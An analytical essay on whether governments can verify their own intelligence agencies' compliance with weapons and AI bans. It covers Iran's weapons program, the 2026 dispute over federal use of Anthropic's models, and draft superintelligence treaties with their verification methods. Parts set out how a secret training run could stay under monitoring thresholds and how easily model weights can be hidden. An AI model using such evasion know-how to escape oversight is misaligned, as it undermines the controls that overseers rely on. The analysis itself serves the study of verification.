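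In 2018 Israel took documents from a Tehran warehouse, and it has since released some of them. They include records from 2003 in which officials discussed dividing the work so that some of it could go on openly under scientific or civilian labels while the rest stayed secret. If the records are genuine, the officials responsible for the weapons project planned the successor arrangement at about the time of the halt. Iran has called the archive a fabrication. Israel also chose which papers to release, and it wanted to discredit the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

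These papers do not prove that Khamenei approved the arrangement. But he must have known of its leader, Fakhrizadeh, because after the assassination he publicly called for Fakhrizadeh's scientific work to continue in all its fields. That fits tacit approval much better than it fits a rogue team, though Khamenei may have had only SPND's permitted defense research in mind.

### What officials have said since 2025

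In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. *US Intelligence Says Iran Is 'Not Building a Nuclear Weapon'*, an article on the campaign site Antiwar.com, quotes her as adding that Iran's leader, Khamenei, "has not authorized the nuclear weapons program he suspended in 2003". Her statement was about Khamenei's decision and leaves open the possibility that somebody was doing preparatory research, with or without his knowledge.

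The IAEA instead looked for signs of activity. In a May 2025 report, it concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and it had no credible indications that such a program was continuing. The next month its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. These statements do not rule out smaller or less organized work. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June, Iran restricted the inspectors' access, so the IAEA had much less evidence about later work.

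American statements from 2026 deal more with Iran's capacity than with whether its work was permitted. Gabbard's written testimony of March 18 stated that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the attacks. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) reported that she did not repeat this finding when she spoke to senators, and that it contradicted President Donald Trump's justifications for the war he was then fighting against Iran. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) described the result as "mixed signals".

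By then the leader who had suspended the program was no longer in charge. American intelligence believes that his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, is far more interested in nuclear weapons than he was and wants a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report of July 24, whose sources cautioned that much of the intelligence dated from before the war. The new leader has approved a memorandum with Washington in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, but he said he disagreed with it "as a matter of principle". If he does want a warhead, scientists who resume work on one will be obeying him. Gordon had thought a later president might want the CIA's toxin, and a team kept together in Tehran similarly gives a new leader the option of restarting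 the program.

The elder Khamenei's religious ruling, or fatwa, against nuclear weapons is also hard to interpret. Antiwar.com dates it to 2003 and Ynet to the 1990s. If the earlier date is right, the Amad Plan ran for years while the ruling stood. Khamenei may have allowed the plan, the weapons officials may have ignored him, or everyone involved may have taken the ruling to forbid having a bomb but not learning how to build one.

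### Records that would settle the question

Outsiders can sometimes establish what a site is for. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed about 40 characteristics, such as security, waste treatment and air pressure, that help distinguish a germ weapons plant from a legitimate one. Leitenberg found the list quite reasonable. On research, he had concluded in 1970 that people judge a single experiment largely by what they already believe about the country's program, and he admitted that this was circular. But evidence from a site cannot show who approved the work. An investigator needs dated papers from several levels of government to establish that.

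| | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized work | A White House limit that predates the project and clearly covers it, or reports to the White House that concealed the work | A halt order that covers the later modeling, and false assurances to the Supreme Leader's office |
| Tacitly approved work | Briefing papers that reached the president's staff and drew no objection | Budgets and progress reports from Fakhrizadeh's group that senior officials received and let pass |
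| Work the order never covered | White House guidance that defines "vulnerability studies" broadly enough to include the project | A halt order that stops weapon design but leaves out theoretical research or declared enrichment |

The American papers probably exist, because lawyers wrote opinions and officials from several departments argued over them. The most useful would be the CIA's original legal opinion on Clear Vision, the State Department's dissent, and anything the Defense Threat Reduction Agency wrote when it decided it need not tell the White House about Bacchus. Bacchus would look much more like evasion if the agency's officials kept quiet because they expected the White House to refuse than if they were careless and never considered the question.

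In Iran the most important document is the 2003 order, but it may never have existed as a single document, and officials may have been told to stop only orally. In that case the written record would begin with their notes on what they took the order to mean, and those same officials would be the only witnesses to what it said.

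## How intelligence agencies have responded to orders about AI

The main American orders to intelligence agencies about AI are public, unlike Iran's 2003 halt order, so outsiders can compare their wording with what the agencies did. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, contained the first full set of rules. Its recipients included the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA.

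### The rules in force

A framework that accompanied NSM-25 barred agencies from some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights or removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to follow safety practices such as testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those practices in writing for up to a year, but could not waive the prohibitions. Each agency also had to inventory its high-impact uses every year and report its waivers to senior officials.

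The framework restricted how agencies used AI but did not limit how capable a system they could build. An agency could have developed superintelligence without violating the framework, as long as it did not use the system for a forbidden purpose.

Little of this remains in force. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. The Institute for Law & AI had pointed out in late 2024 that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day in office. He took more than 16 months, so the Biden rules were still in force during the first months of the dispute described below.

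NSPM-11's own short list of prohibitions bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban covers only what the law already forbids, and an agency's own lawyers will often decide what is lawful, as the CIA's did with its model of a Soviet bomblet. Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a fuller policy with reporting requirements and a classified annex. If they missed that date, the agencies have had no detailed government-wide list of forbidden uses since June.

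Waivers under Trump's NSPM-11 let an agency keep a supplier the White House disapproves of, rather than skip a safety practice, as Biden's did. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year. The head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

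Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum relaxes controls on AI. The privacy group EPIC says it does in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as more cautious than Trump's earlier approach. For intelligence agencies, EPIC's description fits better, because the memorandum's first instruction is to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

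European law leaves intelligence agencies' use of AI almost entirely to national governments. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor operates them. The Act would, however, apply to a system that a spy service shares with the police for ordinary law enforcement.

### The order to stop using Claude

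The best-documented order to stop using an AI system applied to one supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

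On the afternoon of February 27, 2026, Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War". About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that it would serve the department for no more than six months. He signed the formal papers on March 3. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. These instructions applied to the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department and intercepts foreign communications.

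Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's purchasing and personnel agencies cut off Claude the same day. A State Department official told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls to block its staff from using the company's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons and is the most secretive office in this part of the court's account, issued stop-work orders within days. The court's list doesn't include the CIA or the NSA, so it doesn't show whether intelligence services responded as quickly.

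This order had advantages that Nixon's order on toxins lacked. It was addressed to every agency, and administrators could carry out much of it by blocking a website. A supplier also knows its customers, so an agency that secretly kept using Claude through Anthropic or its partners would have had to trust people outside the government to stay quiet.

### What the courts left in force

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, called the defense statute below, covers only the Defense Department's national security systems. The other, called the procurement statute, applies to procurement across the federal government.

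On March 26 Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the defense statute. She delayed her injunction, which took effect on April 2. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Lin (2026) added that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could lawfully move to other suppliers.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the designation under the procurement statute in place (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The judges declined to force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during an active conflict, but they did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

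The status of the 180-day removal order was less clear. Lin later treated it as based on Hegseth's announcement and the defense statute, both of which she had blocked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes it as a consequence of the procurement-statute designation, which survived. So in April, an NSA lawyer could have argued either that the agency had to remove Anthropic's products by September or that no valid order required it to.

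| Date in 2026 | Orders in force | Transition period | The NSA's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 to April 1 | Trump's and Hegseth's directives, and from March 3 both designations | Six months, later set at 180 days from March 5 | Could keep using existing products while phasing them out |
| April 19, first report of NSA use of Mythos Preview | Procurement-statute designation, and arguably the removal order | Until September 1 | No waiver reported, and the phase-out may not have covered a new model |
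| June, loss of Mythos 5 | The same, plus NSPM-11 and a Commerce Department order to Anthropic | Until September 1 for removal, with none reported for the Commerce order | The Commerce order was not addressed to the agency |
| After September 25 | Procurement-statute designation, upheld on appeal | Expired | Would probably need an exception to keep using the products |

### The NSA and Mythos Preview

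On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. The company limited access to about 40 organizations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. Twelve days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model. The report relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. The Pentagon declined to comment and the NSA did not respond.

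Later reports agreed, though most also relied on unnamed people. TechSpot relayed a *Financial Times* report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA and that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. It was not clear whether the agency had used the model in a live operation. The best named source is Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An unnamed official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Both accounts imply that the government was using the model in sensitive work and that the agency's director had discussed it with at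 least one of its overseers.

The NSA was probably not defying the president. If it started using Mythos no earlier than the April 7 announcement, Lin's injunction had already suspended the president's directive. White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17 and discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the president's budget office was preparing procedures for agencies to use the model, and NASA, which had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic in February, had begun deploying it. The White House also refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which listed the NSA among the existing users. The officials deciding who could have Mythos probably knew that the NSA had it.

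The case that the agency was disobeying Hegseth is somewhat stronger. He had promised a transition "to a better and more patriotic service", and adopting Anthropic's newest model looks like the opposite. But he had also said that the company would continue to provide its services for up to six months, without limiting which models those could include. He or his deputies may also have privately approved the NSA's use of the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's case against Anthropic, called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" on March 2, but two days later he told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

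Nobody has published a document giving the NSA permission, and the White House seems to have avoided the question. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 10 that the White House was still silent while agencies asked for the tools. This silence has some of the advantages of plausible denial, because the government could use the model while its lawyers told a court that the supplier was dangerous, and no official had to sign anything that contradicted them.

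Axios reported in April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, did not have access to Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed the agency. The agency belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which had blocked Anthropic's tools in March. That may explain why it lacked access, but the agency had also lost staff and influence over the previous year.

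### Why parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer in response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter. Later that month, two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 and that some analysts had learned of the loss on a Friday.

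The analysts lost access because the supplier was restricted, not because their agency obeyed an order. The Commerce Department had not told the NSA to stop using anything, and its letter did not exclude the analysts, since the NSA requires its employees to be American citizens. The official who disputed Warner's account said the agency's test teams had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, which would also mean that their access depended on the supplier.

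This is a very effective way to stop an agency, because nobody has to find the custodian, persuade him that the order applies to him or search his storeroom. But it works only while the supplier runs the model. Lin found it undisputed that once a Claude model is installed on the Defense Department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. One of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of Mythos under existing arrangements. If the agency had its own copy of a model's weights, only its staff could have deleted them.

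The government has also made it harder to control agencies' AI through the supplier. A week before the June shutdown, Trump directed national security agencies in NSPM-11 to ensure that no company could "prevent use of" or disable an AI system the agencies depended on. The same sentence mentions the government's "knowledge and approval", so officials could read it as allowing shutdowns that the government orders. But the simplest way to comply is to install models where the company cannot reach them, and then the president could not use the company to turn them off either. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products do not suit them, and requires a plan for high-security computing facilities.

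The D.C. Circuit's final decision, on September 25, also weakened suppliers. The judges voted two to one to uphold the designation under the procurement statute. They held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. A month earlier, Lin had ruled that Trump's and Hegseth's actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but she could not remove the procurement designation. Contractors must still treat it as binding, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A company that builds limits into a model sold to a spy agency now risks losing the government's business because of them.

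### What a purchasing dispute leaves out

Trump told the agencies to stop buying a dangerous capability from one company, not to give it up, and Hegseth wanted fewer limits on what the replacement could do. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. An agency that obeyed would have lost a preferred product for a while, a much smaller sacrifice than a Soviet weapons institute faced in 1992. Even so, an agency reportedly started using the barred company's next model within weeks. This suggests that a clearly better system can be hard to resist, but it is weak evidence of disobedience because the White House apparently tolerated it.

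The dispute also led to a lawsuit from a supplier, an obstacle Nixon did not face because no company depended on selling shellfish toxin to the CIA. Anthropic had a commercial reason to challenge the order in court, and Judge Lin suspended it within five weeks. A president who bans a kind of AI should expect lawsuits from firms that sell it, and an agency that wants to continue using it can wait for the result. Lin objected that the order punished speech, so a ban that applied equally to every developer would avoid that weakness.

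No one in the dispute is known to have built a forbidden system. A secret laboratory training its own model would have no outside supplier to restrict, and perhaps no company would know what the laboratory was doing. The leak to Axios came within two weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview, which dozens of organizations were already using. The CIA's toxin stayed secret for five years partly because so few people had reason to know about it.

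### The White House accord and Clayton's force

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on what they call "super intelligence". The phrase is misleading because the administration now uses it for AI in general, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence that some people want to ban. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. No reported term of the accord requires the NSA or any other government agency to admit an auditor.

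Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth as a member and Michael as one of three vice chairs. The force will coordinate with the Pentagon and other departments and recommend how the government should respond to AI risks. Its reported charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Trump said the force would also consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

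The force therefore deals with government agencies mainly as partners and advisers. It could recommend rules for them, and its report is supposed to cover civil liberties, but nobody has said it can inspect them. Its leadership would also make inspections awkward, because Clayton heads the intelligence community, and Hegseth and Michael help run the department that contains the NSA. If the president asked the force whether an intelligence agency was hiding a forbidden AI system, he would be asking the officials responsible for the agencies, much as Yeltsin asked the old weapons establishment to close its own program.

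The force held its first meeting in the week of October 12. It adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability", according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState that relayed a CNBC interview with Clayton. The third study could include models that agencies run themselves, but Clayton has talked about companies. On television on October 17, he said his priority was a system for AI developers to report incidents. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites.

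Democrats in Congress objected that a task force could not replace enforceable rules. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, the Justice Department created a separate task force in early November to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters. That task force also looks for threats outside the government. Clayton's group has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027. By then, Democrats will control both houses of Congress and the committees that can question the NSA about what it kept.

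## What a superintelligence ban would require of a state's own agencies

No government has publicly forbidden its own agencies to build superintelligence, so the best guides to what such an order would involve are draft treaties, none of which any state has adopted. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. It has 15 articles and is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gives more power to an international agency. *An international treaty to implement a global compute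 cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter treaty.

### What the drafts demand of secret agencies

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, a member state may not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and it must stop anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. The article names no ministry or service, but it covers a state's army and intelligence agencies because they are parts of the state. Nathan Gordon argued that Nixon's order on toxins bound only the military, but Article I would not support a similar argument. Miotti would have each state prohibit "civilian or military" systems above his limit. An intelligence agency might claim that its systems are neither, but that claim would not be very convincing.

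Officials also need a definition of superintelligence they can apply before they build anything. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a system will be able to do. They and Miotti therefore limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Both proposals forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In the MIRI draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and a lower limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. The coalition would treat any unauthorized work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an agency could not excuse a forbidden run by claiming a more modest aim.

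The MIRI draft would also control chips. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into declared facilities. They would give the coalition's technical body a register of each cluster's location and chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Even a broken chip would count as working until the technical body had arranged to certify its destruction. Nobody asked the CIA for an inventory or a certificate of destruction in 1970.

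| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified sites | Covered, with less physical access for foreigners at sensitive ones | Covered, with methods adjusted to national security | Covered in principle, with no special procedure |
| Who inspects | Member states, chiefly the US and China | An international agency | Left to later negotiation |
| Who can order a visit to a suspected site | The US and China, by consensus | A majority of a 15-member council | Left to later negotiation |
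| Main exceptions | Clusters of up to 16 H100s, training below 10^22 FLOP, existing models, approved safe uses | Much the same | Systems below 10^24 FLOP, with regulation above 10^21 |

Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies and militaries "may not want any monitoring of their data centers". They suggest more automated monitoring for these sites, but the agency would still have to show that its chips were not doing forbidden work. If the technical body could not verify this, the agency would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

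The rules for visiting a suspected site are weaker. A state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but in the main MIRI draft both the United States and China must first agree to send them. Either government could therefore block visits to its own sites, perhaps because its leader believed an agency's false assurance. In the version published with the book, a majority of the council decides, so no single government could stop a visit. Both versions allow at most 20 such visits per country per year and let the inspected state approve the inspectors.

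None of the drafts explains how a head of government should check his own secret agencies. The MIRI draft requires each state to have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes forbidden work, but it does not require that agency to have authority over the intelligence services. A president could give it that authority or let the services certify their own compliance.

### What the exceptions allow

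The Biological Weapons Convention's exception for protective research let agencies decide for themselves what counted as defense. The CIA, for example, built a replica of a Soviet bomblet to learn what it could do, with approval from the agency's own lawyers. The closest equivalent in the MIRI draft is a clause that lets the technical body approve safety evaluations, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe", even above 10^24 FLOP. An agency that wanted to build a dangerous model to learn what a rival's could do would have to apply to this outside body, and either Washington or Beijing could refuse.

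Under the MIRI draft, agencies could keep running the models they already had. They could also do research on specific applications and train small models without telling anyone. Miotti's treaty is stricter about existing systems because it bans "possession and use" as well as development. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and Miotti's treaty would require an agency to delete any of these it held. His treaty resembles Nixon's order, which covered existing stocks, while the MIRI draft mainly bans making new systems.

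### A data center, a model and a vial

A large training run is much harder to hide than the CIA's toxin, which the agency could keep in a freezer for almost nothing. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost over $300 million, not including the building. A reviewer should notice that much spending even in a secret budget. The project would also need electricians, cooling engineers and a large power supply.

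The finished model takes up much less space. Scher and colleagues write that today's systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An agency can also copy the model, like Project Coast's technical papers, without leaving a gap for an inspector to find.

Algorithms and expertise take up even less space, since a new training method may fit in a short document or a few people's memories. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, but accept that some research might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

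A ban is therefore easiest to verify while a system is still in training. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterward they would also have to control how people run AI, which takes far fewer chips than training it. If a leader waited until his agency had a superintelligence and then ordered it deleted, he would find it harder to check that the agency had obeyed than Nixon would have, since Nixon's officials could have weighed the toxin.

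### How long the smallest monitored cluster would need

Monitoring begins just above 16 H100s, so a cluster of that size shows how much training the draft leaves unwatched. The time it needs is the training limit divided by the cluster's working speed. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many, 1.98 × 10^15, on the less precise 8-bit numbers that some developers use. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, meaning that the chips achieve half their maximum speed in practice. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The result is

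10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. With 16-bit numbers it would be about four. The same cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, and the limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model in about 73 days.

Larger clusters are much faster, and they are also easier to find. Scher and colleagues set out a timetable for registering them.

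| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls shortly before a cluster that started training on the first day would reach the limit. That leaves little margin for delay, and a resistant agency can stall for a long time, as Argentina's air force did over its missile inventory. The timetable also conflicts with Article V of the draft, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster, including those for which the timetable allows two years.

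Better algorithms would let the cluster produce a more capable AI with the same 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a level of ability that 16 chips need two years to reach today would take them about eight months after one year of progress, 81 days after two and 27 days after three. To keep the same limit on what people could build, governments would have to lower the threshold from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years.

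Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. A second improvement of that size would reduce the two years to about 100 days. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on training methods as well as the training itself. The research restrictions are the hardest part of the ban to check, but without them the chip limits would soon have little effect.

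The claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient also depends on when governments act. The November 2025 paper included the condition "if implemented today", and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the phrase in a conference version the following July. The paper based the limits on the algorithms of mid-2025. If the threefold trend has continued, a run at the limit now achieves what would then have taken about three times as much compute.

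### What each kind of evidence can reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND that had not been peer reviewed, describes six ways to verify limits on AI. Three use devices built into chips or attached to them, and three rely on people. The paper considers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months, at the speed assumed above, would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI limit. The paper's conclusions are therefore more useful for large secret projects than for runs just over the limit.

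**Chip registers.** A register shows which chips an agency admits to having, so on its own it depends entirely on the agency's honesty. Checking it against the manufacturers' sales records makes it much more useful. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage. The sales records already exist but have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million Nvidia H100 chips into China.

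An inspector inside a building can see whether it is a data center without having to trust the agency, but he needs access and a reason to visit that building. Inspectors know how to count equipment, but methods for checking what the chips are doing are much less developed. Baker and colleagues conclude that chip-based methods can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security features that could withstand a capable state. Until then, they would rely on inspectors who stay on site or on switching the chips off.

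**Power and construction.** Large sites need substations and transmission lines, and they give off heat. Satellites can already detect all of these, so the evidence does not depend on the agency's honesty. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The same paper cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, few enough for governments to examine one by one. But this evidence is reliable only for clusters of roughly 10,000 chips or more. At the same power per chip, 16 H100s would draw about 21 kilowatts, too little to stand out.

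Interviewing AI researchers could help reveal a secret program, because few people can build a leading model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they quote an Amazon research director who would trust fewer than 150 people to build such a model. Interviewers could ask these people what they work on and notice when several move to a government laboratory. Governments could start interviews immediately, but the results depend on staff telling the truth, and Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness unclear. Under the MIRI draft, a researcher's home state could also oversee the interviews. This may protect the researcher from mistreatment, but he is unlikely to accuse his agency if one of its officers is in the room.

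**Whistleblowers.** Insiders can reveal forbidden research and other things that no satellite or register would show. It takes only one honest person to report a project, so larger projects are harder to keep secret. Suppose each member of staff independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year (an invented figure). With three people, about as many as decided to keep the CIA's toxin, the chance of at least one report that year is 3%. With 150 people, it is 78%. The real chance would be lower if the agency chose its staff for loyalty, because their decisions would not be independent.

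The drafts differ most in how they protect whistleblowers. Miotti's asks states for "appropriate protections" without defining them, and only civilian developers would have a duty to share evidence of danger. The MIRI draft explicitly covers public officials and contractors. It forbids dismissing or prosecuting them, cancels secrecy agreements that would stop them from reporting, and has member states offer them asylum. An intelligence officer could therefore tell a foreign government about a secret program, and his own government could not punish him. Few governments now allow anything close to that, so it may be harder to negotiate than the chip limits. A leader who wants to know what his agency is doing could start with a more modest version, a protected channel for reporting to his own office.

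Other governments can learn about a secret program from intercepted messages, spies and defectors, without the agency's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year, but Scher and colleagues accept that spying on work inside a rival's military facilities may not be feasible. Leaders could also rarely check what they were told, as in Argentina.

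The MIRI draft would at least give foreign governments a way to raise their suspicions. A government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Its leader would have to ask the agencies what they were doing, as Helms never properly did about the toxin. But the procedure would add little if the leader merely passed on their answer.

Baker and colleagues regard their six methods as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. That is plausible for a whole country but less certain inside a single secret agency, where the same few managers may keep the register, receive the inspectors and choose the staff. The sales records, power data and foreign intelligence are the most valuable to a head of government because those managers do not control them.

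### Whether states would open secret sites

The most obvious objection is that states will not let foreigners into secret facilities. Russia's military biological institutes stayed closed to inspectors even though Yeltsin's government had promised access. Data centers may be even harder to open, because the computers inspectors want to examine could also hold intelligence files. Under the main MIRI draft, the technical body would have to pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing, so an American agency that registered a secret cluster would reveal its location to China. Under the version published with the book, the international agency would keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

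Earlier treaties offer mixed evidence. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. They acknowledge that such precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it would work for AI. They modeled their short-notice visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested no such visits in its first 25 years. The American law implementing the Convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

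Supporters of a ban have several replies to the worry that inspections would expose secrets. Under the MIRI draft, governments would keep AI chips apart from other computers, so inspectors could examine them without going near unrelated files. Inspectors can also learn something from outside a site. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, they monitored the gates of former missile plants and could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles as they left. Scher and colleagues doubt that watching the perimeter would be enough for a data center, but cameras and sealed sensors inside could supply much of the missing information. An agency that still objected could protect its secrets by giving up its large clusters.

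These replies might satisfy a government that wanted an agreement and needed a tolerable way to comply, but not one that wanted to keep a forbidden project. A leader who wants to know whether his own agency is obeying can send domestic inspectors with the necessary clearances, as de Klerk did when he appointed an auditor for South Africa's bombs. Other countries would have little reason to trust those inspectors, so a treaty would need foreign inspectors too.

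### Whether fear would outweigh usefulness

Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would act. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them, and that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. The CIA's toxin posed no such threat to the men who kept it. An agency that accepted the argument would place a negative value on keeping the weapon, so under the simple condition for defiance it would have no reason to disobey. Frightened staff would also be more willing to report a secret project, and a frightened leader would be less likely than Yeltsin to lose interest after signing a decree.

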